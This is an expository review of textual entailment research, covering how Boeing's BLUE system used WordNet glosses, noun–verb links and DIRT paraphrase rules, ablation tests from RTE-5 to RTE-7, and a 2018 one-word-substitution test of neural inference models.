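Such results do not show that the knowledge is useless. Sammons and colleagues argue that a single label per pair is too crude to show what a component contributes. In their example, T mentions "the purchase of LexCorp by BMI", and H is "BMI acquired another company". To infer H from T, a program has to recognize that LexCorp is a company, turn the noun "purchase" into a verb, make BMI the subject, and know that whoever purchases something acquires it. If a developer adds the last fact but the program still cannot handle the noun, its answer stays wrong and the score does not change. The developer may then discard a fact that the program needed.

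They proposed that researchers mark every pair with the steps it requires. In a pilot, two annotators did this for 210 RTE-5 pairs. Coreference was needed in 35% of the pairs, simple rewrite rules (such as inferring "acquire" from "purchase") in 33%, and numeric reasoning in only 4%. The annotators' agreement was mostly good, though lower for rewrite rules (a kappa of 0.580) than for numeric reasoning (0.847).

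These marks let the researchers see which kinds of pairs a system got wrong. One anonymous system came third at RTE-5 with 67.0% but failed on all ten pairs that needed numeric reasoning. Another failed on 69% of the pairs in which a name or number in H did not match the one in T, as when T gives the price of LexCorp as $2 billion and H gives it as $3.4 billion. A developer can act on findings like these, but could not have learned of the failures in numeric reasoning from the overall score.

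Sammons and colleagues also trained a program to predict the labels from the annotators' marks alone. It got 97% right, but they caution that this does not mean anyone has solved the task. Some of the marks, such as "missing argument", apply only to negative pairs and so reveal the label. Without them, the program got 75% right.

Rarity remains a problem even when the steps are marked. Cabrio and Magnini (2014) argue that many kinds of inference occur too seldom in the RTE data for a system to learn them from examples. Rare kinds also have little effect on the score. If 4% of pairs need numeric reasoning, a test of 600 pairs contains about 24 of them. A program that had been guessing on those pairs and then learned to do the arithmetic perfectly would gain about 12 correct answers, or two percentage points, provided it also got every other step in those pairs right.

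## Adding definitions and noun–verb links to WordNet

In 2007, Clark and colleagues sorted the RTE-3 pairs by the knowledge they require. A year later, they reported on an attempt to supply some of that knowledge. They were working on four additions to WordNet: labels for the links between related nouns and verbs, logical versions of the glosses, hand-written theories of basic notions such as change and cause, and scripts for stock situations such as a bombing. They also tested Boeing's BLUE on 250 pairs of their own, but only the glosses, out of the four additions, played any part in the results.

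Many RTE systems at the time measured how similar the two passages in each pair were. Clark and colleagues refused to do this, although they knew their scores would be lower as a result. They wanted a program that works out the scene a text describes, and they regarded RTE scores as one way to measure progress towards it.

### How BLUE compared two passages

BLUE first parsed each sentence and rewrote it as a set of short logical clauses. "A soldier was killed in a gun battle" became three clauses:

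- object(kill01, soldier01): the soldier is the object of the killing.
- in(kill01, battle01): the killing happened in the battle.
- modifier(battle01, gun01): "gun" modifies "battle".

The number in "kill01" marks it as one particular killing. The relations come from grammar, so the last clause does not specify whether people fought the battle with guns or over them.

BLUE then enriched T by adding a rule's conclusion whenever T's clauses met the rule's condition. Clark and Harrison give an example from RTE-4 in which, according to T, George Bush has arrived in the UK. DIRT has a rule that whoever arrives in a place visits it, so BLUE could add that Bush visits the UK, which was the hypothesis.

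Finally, BLUE compared H with the enriched T and accepted H if every clause of H matched a separate clause of T that was equally or more specific. By this test, "A man loves a woman" entails "A person likes a person", because men and women are people and loving is a way of liking. The reverse does not hold, because a person might not be a man.

BLUE's matching was deliberately loose. It ignored word class, so "destruction" could match "destroyed", and it let "of" match any relation and "by" match the subject of a verb. "The bomb destroyed the shrine" therefore matched "The destruction of the shrine by the bomb". It did not match "The destruction of the bomb by the shrine", because the shrine is the object of "destroyed" and "by" could match only a subject.

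BLUE did not choose a single sense for each word either. It matched two words if any sense of one fitted any sense of the other. The team found that this worked better than choosing a sense early, but it caused some odd mistakes. In one RTE-4 pair, BLUE inferred from "falling food prices" in T that food prices are on the increase. One sense of "fall" in WordNet is to accrue, as an inheritance falls to an heir, and WordNet classifies an accrual as a kind of increase.

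### Labels for noun–verb links

WordNet's roughly 21,000 links between related verb and noun senses did not record the noun's role in the action. Clark and colleagues use the sentence "The Zoopraxiscope was invented by Mulbridge" to show why this is a problem. (The zoopraxiscope was an early projector of moving pictures, and its inventor was actually named Muybridge.) The sentence implies that Mulbridge was the device's inventor, but not that he was the invention. With unlabeled links, a program can connect both "inventor" and "invention" to "invented" but cannot determine which one describes Mulbridge.

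The team's labels make these links fully morphosemantic. "Inventor" is labeled "agent", so a program can infer that the inventor is whoever did the inventing. "Invention" is the result, so it must refer to the device. Similarly, "Detroit produces fast cars" entails that Detroit's product is fast, but not that its production is fast.

The nine main labels include agent (employer), undergoer (employee), instrument (shredder), recipient (grantee), result (product), vehicle (cruiser) and the event itself (employment). Five other labels were rarer. A program suggested a label for each pair based on the noun's form and its place in WordNet's hierarchy, and a person then checked it. This was much faster than entering every label by hand.

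The checking was necessary because word endings are a poor guide to meaning. Fellbaum, Osherson and Clark (2007), in *Putting Semantics into WordNet's "Morphosemantic" Links*, inspected thousands of noun–verb pairs and found far less regularity than they had expected. The most regular pattern was that a noun ending in "-er" or "-or" names the verb's agent, but according to Chalub, Real and colleagues, in *Semantic Links for Portuguese*, this held for only two thirds of the examples listed in the 2007 study.

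A newer count is somewhat more favorable. In *Expanding and Enhancing Derivational and Morphosemantic Relations in Princeton WordNet*, Stoyanova, Leseva and colleagues (2025) report that 76.8% of "-er" nouns are agents and 11.7% are instruments, with the rest spread over ten other relations. In *Semantic Analysis of Verb-Noun Derivation in Princeton WordNet*, Barbu Mititelu, Leseva and Stoyanova (2021) give examples of these other relations, such as a sweetener, which is a material, and a bomber, which is a vehicle. A program that treated every "-er" noun as an agent would therefore be wrong about a quarter to a third of the time.

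WordNet's hierarchy can prevent many of these errors. If an "-er" noun names a person, it is an agent, and if it names an artifact, it is most likely an instrument. Other endings are less reliable. Only 59.3% of "-ee" nouns are undergoers, and 19.8% are agents, such as "escapee" (someone who escapes). In more than a fifth of the pairs that Stoyanova and colleagues collected, the noun is identical to the verb, so it has no ending to indicate its role. "To barrel" means to put something in barrels, and the noun "barrel" can mean either the container (a location) or the quantity inside it (an undergoer).

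Human checking did not remove every error. When Chalub and colleagues transferred the labels to a Portuguese version of WordNet, they found the noun "suspect", in the sense of a defendant, linked to the verb "suspect" as its agent. A program that relied on this label would infer that the defendant suspects someone. Chalub and colleagues were also surprised that Princeton had never included the released list of 17,739 pairs in WordNet's official distribution.

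The newsagent inference requires such a label, but RTE scores would seldom show whether a program had the labels. Clark and Harrison noticed in 2009 that things usually have the same roles in the text and the hypothesis, even when the hypothesis does not follow from the text. Hardly anyone would write the hypothesis "The movie directed Danny" for a text in which Danny directed the movie. A program that cannot tell an inventor from an invention would therefore lose few points on ordinary news text.

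### Translating the glosses into logic

The team automatically translated all of WordNet's roughly 110,000 glosses into logical rules, using software from the University of Southern California. The software first turned each gloss into a sentence, such as "Ambition is a strong drive for success". It then parsed the sentence, translated the words into logical fragments and connected the fragments about the same thing. The resulting rule is that if something is an ambition, it is a drive, it is strong and it is for success.

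Most failures occurred in the step that connects the fragments. The program turns "John works" into the fragments that someone is John and that someone works, and it needs a further rule to establish that these are the same person. The fragments stayed unconnected if the parser misread the sentence or nobody had written a rule for its grammar.

The team concentrated on the 5,000 most frequently used "core" meanings. The translation was good for 59.4% of their glosses. Another 38.7% kept all their content but in unconnected pieces, and the remaining 1.9% were badly wrong. Clark and colleagues also give a combined figure of 98.1% for the good and unconnected translations, but this overstates their usefulness. From an unconnected version of "place limits on", a program could infer only that somebody places something and that there are limits. Quality was lower for the full set of glosses.

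BLUE used these rules together with those of an earlier translation project, and they worked as intended in one pair. T is "Britain puts curbs on immigrant labor from Bulgaria and Romania", and H is "Britain restricted workers from Bulgaria". WordNet defines "restrict" in only three words, "place limits on", and T has a close equivalent for each. WordNet lists "put" as a synonym of "place" and "curb" as a synonym of "limit", so whoever puts curbs on something restricts it. Since a laborer is a kind of worker, H follows.

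More often, the glosses contained related information but not the exact fact needed. In another pair, T is "A Union Pacific freight train hit five people", and H is "A locomotive was pulling the train". The gloss for "train" defines it as "public transport provided by a line of railway cars" that a locomotive draws. Taken literally, this means that the locomotive pulls the cars and the train is the transport service they provide, so BLUE could not conclude that the locomotive was pulling the train. A human reader immediately understands what the definition means, and also overlooks that a freight train is not public transport.

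The gap was wider in a pair about an orchestra. T is "The Philharmonic orchestra draws large crowds", and H is that large crowds were drawn to listen to the orchestra. In WordNet's glosses, an orchestra is a collection of musicians, a musician plays an instrument, music is sound that instruments produce, and to listen is to perceive sound. The glosses omit the fact that playing an instrument makes it produce sound. Even with this fact, a program could infer only that the crowds would hear the orchestra. It would also have to know that people go to concerts to listen.

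Definitions are also meant to identify a meaning, not to record everything people know about a thing. Clark and Harrison point out that WordNet defines "marry" as "take in marriage", from which nobody could learn that married people usually live together. Some glosses are too wordy to be useful, such as the one that says a hammer is used "to deliver an impulsive force by striking".

Even the sounder of the two gloss successes at RTE-4 involved some luck. In T, Putin had relieved a man named Kuroyedov from power, and H is that Putin fired him. BLUE used a gloss that defines "relieve" as temporarily freeing someone from obligations, then matched "free" with "fire", which are synonyms in one sense. Being fired is not normally temporary, so this gloss describes a different kind of relief, such as taking over someone's shift.

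### Core theories and scripts

Some facts are too basic for a dictionary to mention. Hobbs, one of the researchers behind the 2008 paper, was writing core theories by hand to cover them. The paper illustrates these with the inference from "The captors freed the hostage" to "The captors let the hostage go free", which seems trivial but takes several steps:

1. To free someone is to cause a change to that person being free.
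2. To "go free" is to change to being free.
3. Whoever causes something does not cause it not to happen.
4. To let something happen is not to cause it not to happen.

The captors caused the hostage to become free, so they did not prevent it, and therefore they let the hostage go free. The theory also allows the reverse inference, from not preventing something to causing it. Clark and colleagues admit that this is sometimes wrong. For example, people who do not stop the rain have not made it rain. The hostage example needs only the inference from causing something to not preventing it.

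Hobbs's *Deep Lexical Semantics* describes sixteen core theories with 380 axioms, and a plan to connect them to about 450 word meanings that concern events. Hobbs argues that writing axioms by hand is feasible for several thousand common words, though not for 100,000. He also argues that automatic methods are too unreliable for this purpose. For example, they can find that "married" is highly correlated with "divorced", but it is also highly correlated with "murdered".

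DIRT's rules also handle complex meanings poorly. Hobbs and Montazeri's *The Deep Lexical Semantics of Event Words* uses the example "The grades on the midterm ranged from 33 to 96". A program with the paper's definition of "range" should be able to answer that somebody got 33, that nobody got 22 and that somebody may have got 44. To support these answers, the definition has to mention a scale, its two ends, a grade at each end and the position of all the other grades, which is more detail than DIRT's rules can express.

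Scripts were meant to handle inferences that depend on the whole situation. In one example, T is "A dawn bomb attack devastated a major shrine" and H is "The bomb exploded". A rule that bombs explode would give the right answer, but it would also apply to "The police destroyed the bomb". The team's script for a bombing lists the usual events in plain English: an attacker plants a bomb in a building, the bomb explodes, and the explosion damages the building and injures or kills people inside. BLUE matches the script to the text, takes the shrine to be the building, and adds the events that T leaves out.

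This script supplies the explosion, but also a planted bomb and casualties. It would be wrong about the casualties if the shrine was empty at dawn, and about the planting if an aircraft dropped the bomb. Such scripts describe what usually happens, so a program also needs a way to withdraw their conclusions when the text contradicts them. Work on both scripts and core theories was at an early stage, and the paper reports no scores for either.

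### Results on 250 pairs

The team's own test suite had 125 pairs in which T entailed H and 125 in which it did not. The sentences were simpler than those in RTE, so that the difficulty lay in the knowledge, not the grammar. If BLUE could neither derive nor refute H, it answered "not entailed". The table gives Clark and colleagues' breakdown of the answers, with percentages calculated from their counts.

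| Basis of the answer | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar alone | 11 | 3 | 79% |
| WordNet's hierarchy and noun–verb links | 14 | 1 | 93% |
| Glosses in logical form | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| DIRT paraphrase rules | 27 | 20 | 57% |
| All inferences | 56 | 25 | 69% |
| No inference found | 97 | 72 | 57% |
| Total | 153 | 97 | 61.2% |

The noun–verb links in this table are the older, unlabeled ones. The team had only recently completed the labels and was still adding them to the software, so the 14 correct answers are not evidence for or against the labels.

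For nearly two thirds of its correct answers, BLUE had inferred nothing and the default answer happened to be right. A program that always answered "not entailed" would have got 125 pairs right. BLUE got 153, so its inferences added a net 28 correct answers, or about 11 percentage points. The default answer was wrong on another 72 pairs, so BLUE found no path to H, good or bad, in more than half of the 125 entailments.

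WordNet's hierarchy, links and glosses together gave BLUE 18 correct answers and two wrong ones, but these 20 pairs are just 8% of the suite. The glosses account for five of them, too few to estimate their accuracy reliably. DIRT decided 47 pairs but was only as accurate as the default answer.

The difference comes from how people and programs collected the knowledge. Lexicographers wrote WordNet's entries one at a time, so most are correct, but there is only about one gloss rule per meaning. Clark and Harrison report that around ten gloss rules typically applied to a sentence at RTE-4, compared with around 1,000 DIRT rules. Having so many DIRT rules makes it much more likely that one of them leads to H. But if about half are unreliable, as the team estimated, they also produce some 500 doubtful conclusions for each sentence, and a single one that matches H is enough to cause a wrong "yes".

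Some of the errors came from ambiguous words. DIRT does not distinguish between word senses, so its rules for "shoot" imply that shooting a basket kills it and that shooting a person scores that person. Other errors came from false rules. In one RTE-4 example, the text reported that the singer R. Kelly was acquitted, but BLUE inferred that he was convicted, because DIRT had a rule leading from "acquitted" to "convicted".

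A false rule could also produce a correct answer. From "The president visited Iraq in September", BLUE inferred that the president traveled to Iraq. It combined a DIRT rule that whoever visits a place flocks to it with WordNet's information that flocking is a kind of traveling. A single person cannot flock to a place, but replacing "flock" with the more general "travel" removed the error.

In at least one pair, DIRT supplied sensible knowledge that made no difference to the score. In T, William Doyle works for an auction house in Manhattan, and in H, he never goes to Manhattan. BLUE rejected H because of DIRT's rule that people go to the places where they work. Without the rule, it would have found no connection between T and H and rejected H by default.

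If the other DIRT answers were all "yes", the default would have been correct on the 20 pairs they got wrong and incorrect on the remaining 26 they got right. Using the whole DIRT collection would then have improved BLUE's score by six pairs out of 250.

### Results on news text

The researchers had written the test suite themselves, so BLUE's performance on pairs written by other people is a useful check. BLUE scored 55.7% on RTE-3, compared with 50.9% for its 2007 predecessor, but the newer figure excludes pairs that BLUE could not translate into logic.

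At RTE-4, the strict version of BLUE reached a conclusion on only 62 of 1,000 pairs, although 650 of the 1,000 were entailments or contradictions. It had reached a conclusion on almost a third of the team's own simple sentences. It was right on 40 of the 62 and scored 51.5% overall on the two-way task, where giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. Clark and Harrison estimate that BLUE missed perhaps a third of the inferences because it misinterpreted the sentences, and they attribute most of the rest to missing knowledge. For example, one text mentions ice in the soil around a landing site on Mars, and the hypothesis is that there is ice on Mars. BLUE lacked the spatial fact that whatever is in the soil around a place on Mars is itself on Mars.

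Letting BLUE leave one clause of H unmatched raised its two-way score at RTE-4 to 56.5%, but Clark and Harrison found this unsatisfying because BLUE could no longer fully explain its answers. With the same allowance at RTE-5, the logical part of the system reached a conclusion on 176 of 600 pairs and was right on 63.6% of them.

For RTE-6 in 2010, Boeing dropped the logical clauses. Clark and Harrison's *BLUE-Lite* describes a system that treats each sentence as an unordered collection of words and uses WordNet and DIRT only to compare the words. A label such as "agent" doesn't help with this comparison, because a collection of words does not record who invented what.

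## Removing knowledge resources to see whether scores fall

Boeing stopped using logical clauses in 2010 but kept the knowledge resources WordNet and DIRT. At RTE-5, 19 of the 20 teams in the main task used at least one such resource. In an ablation test, a team runs its system again without a resource and compares the two scores to find out what the resource contributes. From 2009 to 2011, the RTE organisers required these tests from every team in the main task.

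### Three years of tests

Teams at RTE-5 submitted 82 tests to Bentivogli and colleagues, but they removed exactly one knowledge resource in only 38. In most of the others, they removed a different kind of component, such as a preprocessing step. Teams removed WordNet in 19 tests. Their systems scored higher with WordNet in nine of these, lower in seven and the same in three. The largest gain from WordNet was four percentage points, which two teams recorded, and the largest loss was two.

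Most effects were much smaller. The Association for Computational Linguistics lists the individual results on its page *RTE5*, which has 20 WordNet tests, one more than the organisers counted. In 13 of them, WordNet changed the two-way score by less than one point, and the median effect was one more correct pair out of 600. The best system at RTE-5 lost one point without WordNet and an extension of it, and one pair without DIRT. It lost 6.2 points without its component for recognizing names, numbers and dates.

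RTE-6 and RTE-7 made the search for entailing sentences in news articles, a side task at RTE-5, the main task. Fewer than one candidate sentence in ten entailed the hypothesis, so a program that rejected everything would have been more than 90% accurate. The organisers therefore scored systems by F, which combines precision (the share of the chosen sentences that really entail H) with recall (the share of the entailing sentences that the system finds):

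F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Teams submitted 78 tests at RTE-6, and *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* counts 46 usable ones on knowledge resources. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, counts 16 such tests out of 31 at RTE-7. The table gives the organisers' counts for WordNet.

| Edition | Measure | Tests | Higher with WordNet | Same | Lower with WordNet | Largest loss and gain (points) |
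|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-5 (2009) | Accuracy | 19 | 9 | 3 | 7 | −2.0, +4.0 |
| RTE-6 (2010) | F | 22 | 14 | 0 | 8 | −3.2, +18.3 |
| RTE-7 (2011) | F | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −0.1, +9.8 |

WordNet raised the score in 28 of the 49 tests. Wikipedia did better over the three years, raising it in nine of 13. DIRT raised it in three tests and lowered it in four. FrameNet, a hand-built database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe, raised it in one test out of six and lowered it in four.

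### What lies behind the totals

The 14 gains at RTE-6 averaged 7.5 points, but eight of them came from just three teams, according to the individual results in ACL's *RTE6*. The other six averaged 2.7 points.

The two largest gains, of 15.9 and 18.3 points, came from the University of Jaén, whose system had only two components, one for comparing words through WordNet and one for comparing names. According to NIST's *RTE Track Ablation Tests (Main Task)*, the system's precision without the WordNet component was 4.5%, no better than choosing candidate sentences at random. This shows that the system could not work with names alone, but it is weak evidence of how much useful knowledge WordNet holds.

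Some of the results that count against WordNet are just as hard to interpret. NIST reports that the University of Illinois system scored 3.1 points higher without WordNet, but the team had also reset the threshold at which the system accepted a sentence. The Italian research institute FBK had submitted a system with no knowledge resources, so it tested them by adding them, and NIST reports that adding WordNet lowered its score by 3.2 points. The organisers explain that teams like FBK had left resources out because those resources lowered scores on the development data. Their tests were therefore likely to count against the resources.

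Some of the tests are also not independent. Three of the five gains at RTE-7 came from the University of Tokyo, which submitted three versions of one system. NIST lists identical scores for all three versions without WordNet, so the team was in effect comparing three runs with a single run.

The organisers caution that the results are not fully comparable, because systems used the same resource in different ways. At RTE-5, for example, one team used WordNet only for synonyms, while another counted two words as a match if any two links connected them.

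### How an ablation test can mislead

Suppose that a system answers 600 pairs. With a certain resource, it gets 12 pairs right that it would otherwise get wrong, but it also gets 10 pairs wrong that it would otherwise get right. The resource changes the score by two pairs:

(12 − 10) / 600 = 0.33 percentage points

A developer who sees only this figure may conclude that the resource hardly matters, although it changed 22 answers. Preventing the 10 new errors would raise the gain to two points. The figure also does not show that the resource does more good than harm, because 22 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10 about 83% of the time.

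WordNet similarly raised the F score of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's RTE-6 system by only 0.03 points, but NIST's figures show large changes in precision and recall. For every 100 entailing sentences in the test, the system correctly selected about 47 with WordNet and 38 without it, and wrongly selected about 89 others with WordNet and 55 without it. WordNet led the system to select many more sentences, and the effects of the additional right and wrong answers on F almost cancelled out.

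### Boeing's results in 2009 and 2010

Clark and Harrison ran their 2009 tests on both the development set and the test set. WordNet helped on both, raising BLUE's two-way score by 6.0 points on the development set and 4.0 on the test set. For instance, it supplied the fact that a lineman is an athlete, which BLUE needed to conclude that the football player Ernie Barnes was an athlete. DIRT raised the score by half a point on the development set but lowered it by 1.2 points on the test set.

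DIRT's effect also depended on the scoring. NIST shows that removing it left BLUE's three-way score unchanged.

BLUE used DIRT rules to establish entailment in only 64 of the 600 test pairs. Since about half the rules are bad, Clark and Harrison estimate that good ones were used in roughly 5% of pairs, too few to make much difference after losses to parsing and other errors.

A year later, they tested BLUE-Lite with every combination of the two resources. They also varied how strictly it compared sentences, requiring either every word of H to match a word in T or all but one. The final version chose the strictness separately for each news topic, starting strict and relaxing until it had found at least 45 sentences. The table shows the F scores that Clark and Harrison report for the test set.

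| Resources | Every word must match | One mismatch allowed | Strictness set by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.35 | 40.35 | 40.56 |
| DIRT | 25.47 | 40.55 | 39.57 |
| WordNet | 35.44 | 38.68 | 40.02 |
| Both | 37.20 | 38.74 | 43.99 |

In the final version, removing WordNet lowered the score by 4.4 points and removing DIRT lowered it by 4.0, but removing both lowered it by only 3.4. The separate drops therefore can't be added together to measure what the two resources contributed jointly. Adding either one alone to the bare system lowered the score slightly, probably because each resource changed how many sentences BLUE-Lite found, and therefore how strict it was on each topic.

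Even the four points from DIRT did not recur on the development set, where BLUE-Lite scored 43.27 with WordNet alone and 42.68 with both WordNet and DIRT. An ablation result therefore holds for the particular system, settings and set of pairs tested.

### Testing resources outside a full system

In *Evaluating the Inferential Utility of Lexical-Semantic Resources* (2009), Mirkin, Dagan and Shnarch avoided this dependence by proposing an evaluation method that is not tied to any one system. They applied it to seven prominent resources and found limited recall, meaning that the resources missed many of the inferences they were supposed to supply. They also stressed that a program needs further information to determine where a rule applies.

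*Mining Wikipedia for Large-scale Repositories of Context-Sensitive Entailment Rules*, a later paper from FBK by Kouylekov, Mehdad and Negri, summarises the comparison. Rule collections built automatically by comparing the contexts of words captured more entailments than WordNet. But applying a rule from any source in the wrong context severely damaged performance.

Kouylekov and colleagues tried to overcome the shortage of rules by extracting more from Wikipedia. They measured how closely each word in T was related to each word in H, based on how the words were distributed across the 200,000 most visited articles. If the relation was strong enough, they made a rule that the word in T entails the word in H. This gave them 58,278 rules for the RTE-5 data, compared with 1,106 from WordNet.

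They then ran the same entailment program with one collection of rules at a time. The program measures how much editing it takes to turn T into H by inserting, deleting and replacing words, and a rule makes a replacement count for less. It scored 60.3% on the test set with the Wikipedia rules, 58.6% with the WordNet rules and between 57.3% and 58.8% with three other collections. The Wikipedia collection had more than 50 times as many rules as WordNet, but the program got only about ten more of the 600 pairs right with it.

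Kouylekov and colleagues had expected the rules to help more. They suggest that their program often ignored valid rules because the two words had different grammatical positions in their sentences. The quality of the rules may be another reason. Before the weaker ones were filtered out, the method had produced a rule for 83% of the word pairs in the data, even though most words in a news item cannot entail most words in the hypothesis. The paper lists a link between "Apple" and "Macintosh" among its successes. The words are related, but a story about Apple need not be about a Macintosh.

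Loose rules lowered scores far more at RTE-6. When FBK added rules from Wikipedia to its system, F fell by 23.9 points, according to ACL. It fell by only 3.6 points when the team kept just the rules with a probability above 0.7. False rules probably did more harm in the new task because each hypothesis came with many sentences that did not entail it, and the system could apply a bad rule to any of them.

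### A system that reasoned with WordNet and FrameNet

No team entered a logical system at RTE-6, but work on such systems continued. In *Abductive Reasoning with a Large Knowledge Base for Discourse Processing* (2011), Ovchinnikova, Montazeri and colleagues reported results for Mini-TACITUS, a program that looks for the explanation of a sentence that requires the least to be assumed. The researchers included Hobbs, who was writing the core theories for Boeing's project.

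In their example, T is "John gave a book to Mary" and H is "Mary got a book". The program works as follows:

1. It assigns a cost of 20 to each of the three parts of H ("Mary", "got" and "book"), or 60 in total.
2. FrameNet lists "get" under a type of situation called GETTING. Explaining the verb in this way costs 18 instead of 20, which reduces the total to 58.
3. The program adds what it knows from T. Mary and the book appear there, so they no longer cost anything.
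4. T describes a case of GIVING, and FrameNet records that giving causes getting. The last 18 points disappear as well.

T reduces the cost of H from 58 to 0. The program answers "yes" if the reduction exceeds a threshold it learned from other pairs.

On the 800 test pairs of RTE-2, Mini-TACITUS scored 57% with no knowledge, 63% with FrameNet and WordNet's links, and 61% with WordNet's definitions. The six-point gain equals 48 pairs and is larger than any WordNet effect at RTE-5. But on the quarter of the pairs that came from information extraction, the program scored 50%, no better than guessing.

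The definitions did worse than the links although they supplied about seven times as many rules per sentence. Ovchinnikova and colleagues blame the way the program merged statements that used the same word, which was meant to avoid explaining the same thing twice. A definition of "horseback" brings in the words "on", "back", "of" and "horse", and the program could confuse this "on" with an unrelated "on" elsewhere. The 61% therefore measures the merging procedure as well as the content of the definitions.

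Running time also limited the scores. Both versions gained a point when the researchers allowed 30 minutes per sentence instead of 20, because the program often ran out of time on long sentences before it found the best explanation. Some of its remaining errors may therefore involve facts that it had but did not have time to use.

The researchers also tested the definitions separately from the labeled noun–verb links, such as the one between "buy" and "buyer". The newsagent inference needs both kinds of knowledge. Neither version of Mini-TACITUS had both, so this experiment could not show how the system would perform with both.

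### Four explanations for a small effect

If a score barely changes when a team removes a resource, one explanation is that the pairs did not require the knowledge. Pairs in which H simply repeats part of T do not require it, but the hand counts suggest that most RTE-3 entailments do, at least for a person who has to justify the answer.

The pairs may also have required knowledge that the resource lacked. In one RTE-6 example from Clark and Harrison, T reports that local schools have closed amid fears of a hurricane, and H is "Texas braced for Hurricane Rita". BLUE-Lite lacked the knowledge that closing schools is a way to brace for a hurricane. An ablation cannot detect a gap like this because it only removes knowledge that the resource contains. To find the gap, a researcher has to look for the fact in the resource, as Clark did for the newsagent. The limited recall that Mirkin and colleagues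 found suggests that such gaps were common.

A third explanation is that the resource contained useful facts but the system could not apply them in context. From a sentence saying that the drug Vioxx "could have an impact", BLUE-Lite concluded that Vioxx is a pain drug. One sense of "have" in WordNet is to suffer from an illness, as in having arthritis, and BLUE-Lite matched that sense with "pain". Precision and recall can show that a resource is producing many wrong answers along with the right ones, as they did for the Shanghai system. But someone has to read the individual errors to find out whether the facts were false or the system misapplied true ones.

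Finally, the system may have reached the same answer by matching words. The clearest evidence comes from BLUE-Lite. WordNet raised its F score by 12.1 points when every word of H had to match, but lowered it by 1.7 points when one word could go unmatched. The sentences and the facts in WordNet were the same in both cases, so WordNet contained relevant knowledge that BLUE-Lite could use. But BLUE-Lite could do about as well by ignoring one difficult word as by using WordNet to match it.

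The overall RTE scores are consistent with this explanation. At RTE-3, a program that only counted shared words scored 62.4%, slightly more than the median team's 61.75%. In the other four editions through RTE-5, the median team beat the program by one to five points.

Ablations cannot separate pairs that require no knowledge from pairs in which shared words happen to favor the right answer, because the score is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires changing the pairs. Several of the RTE-6 articles concern Casey Sheehan, an American soldier killed in Iraq, and his mother Cindy, who protested against the war. Clark and Harrison point out that a hypothesis such as "Cindy Sheehan was killed in Iraq" would cause serious problems for a program like theirs. RTE-6 contained no such hypotheses because the organizers took its hypotheses from newspaper articles, and newspapers had not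 made that false claim.

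## Changing one word in a neural model's test

By 2018, neural networks had replaced systems like BLUE, and researchers had begun to test them by altering the sentence pairs. In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took sentences from the networks' training data, changed one word in each, and tested whether the networks could tell if the new sentence followed from the original.

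The networks had learned entailment from SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 labeled pairs. Each T is a photo caption, for which paid online workers wrote one hypothesis per label: entailment, contradiction and neutral (RTE's "unknown"). Most of the networks had no dictionary. They started from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts, and learned the rest from the pairs. One of the best networks scored 87.9% on SNLI's own test, and a version that also used WordNet scored less than a point higher. Either the networks had already learned the word knowledge from the examples, or the test hardly required it.

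### How the test works

For each T, a program made new hypotheses by replacing a single word or short phrase:

- A synonym or hypernym gives an entailment. If a little girl is very sad, she is very unhappy.
- An antonym or an incompatible term gives a contradiction. If a man is holding a saxophone, he is not holding an electric guitar.
- A few replacements turned out to be neutral. A couple drinking wine may or may not be drinking champagne.

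A man could hold both instruments, but under SNLI's rules, annotators assume that the two sentences describe the same event and that T mentions whatever is most prominent in it. RTE had no such rule, so its annotators would have labeled this pair "unknown".

Glockner and colleagues tried to make their test easy apart from the word knowledge it requires. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training pairs. A filter removed odd combinations such as "Michael Syria", which results from replacing "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan". Three people then judged each pair, and a single vote for "incorrect or ungrammatical" disqualified it. People scored an estimated 94.1% on the new test, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's.

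Some of the labels are still doubtful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, cite a premise (T) about a market woman surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". Replacing the tomatoes with pumpkins counts as a contradiction, but replacing them with carrots counts as neutral.

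### What WordNet contributed

The table shows the scores that Glockner and colleagues report for networks trained only on SNLI. The last row gives the score for a simple rule that chooses the label based on how the old word and the new one are related in WordNet, ignoring the rest of the sentence.

| System | Uses WordNet | SNLI test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | No | 84.7% | 51.9% |
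| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | No | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | No | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM | Yes | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup | Yes | – | 85.8% |

KIM is ESIM with WordNet's relations added, so comparing the two works like an ablation test. Adding WordNet raised the score on SNLI's test by 0.7 points, a small effect like many in the ablations of earlier systems. On the new test, it raised the score by 17.9 points, or almost 1,500 pairs. WordNet therefore contained a good deal of knowledge that ESIM lacked and that SNLI's test barely measured.

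The overall scores are easy to misread because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat every system in the table. When Li and colleagues ran the two networks again, ESIM recognized 99% of the entailments but only 47% of the contradictions, while KIM recognized 97% and 79%. KIM still recognized nearly all the entailments, so it did not improve merely by answering "contradiction" more often. The figures also imply that ESIM answered "entailment" for about 4,300 of the 8,193 pairs, although only 982 had that label. When two sentences were almost identical, ESIM tended to accept H whatever the new word was.

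Performance varied greatly with the type of word:

| Type of replacement | Example | ESIM | KIM | WordNet lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | red, blue | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Drinks | lemonade, beer | 63.7% | 96.6% | 94.8% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 25.4% | 70.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinals | fifth, 16th | 21.0% | 56.6% | 40.7% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 3.3% | 5.0% | 100.0% |
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 99.7% | 92.1% | 70.5% |

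ESIM did well on colors, which photo captions often mention, and badly on planets, which they rarely mention. When no contradiction in the training data had the old word in T and the new word in H, ESIM got 40% of the pairs right. With one to four such examples it got 71% right, and with five to nine, 91%. It could learn that two words were incompatible, but it needed to see nearly every pair of words in the training data.

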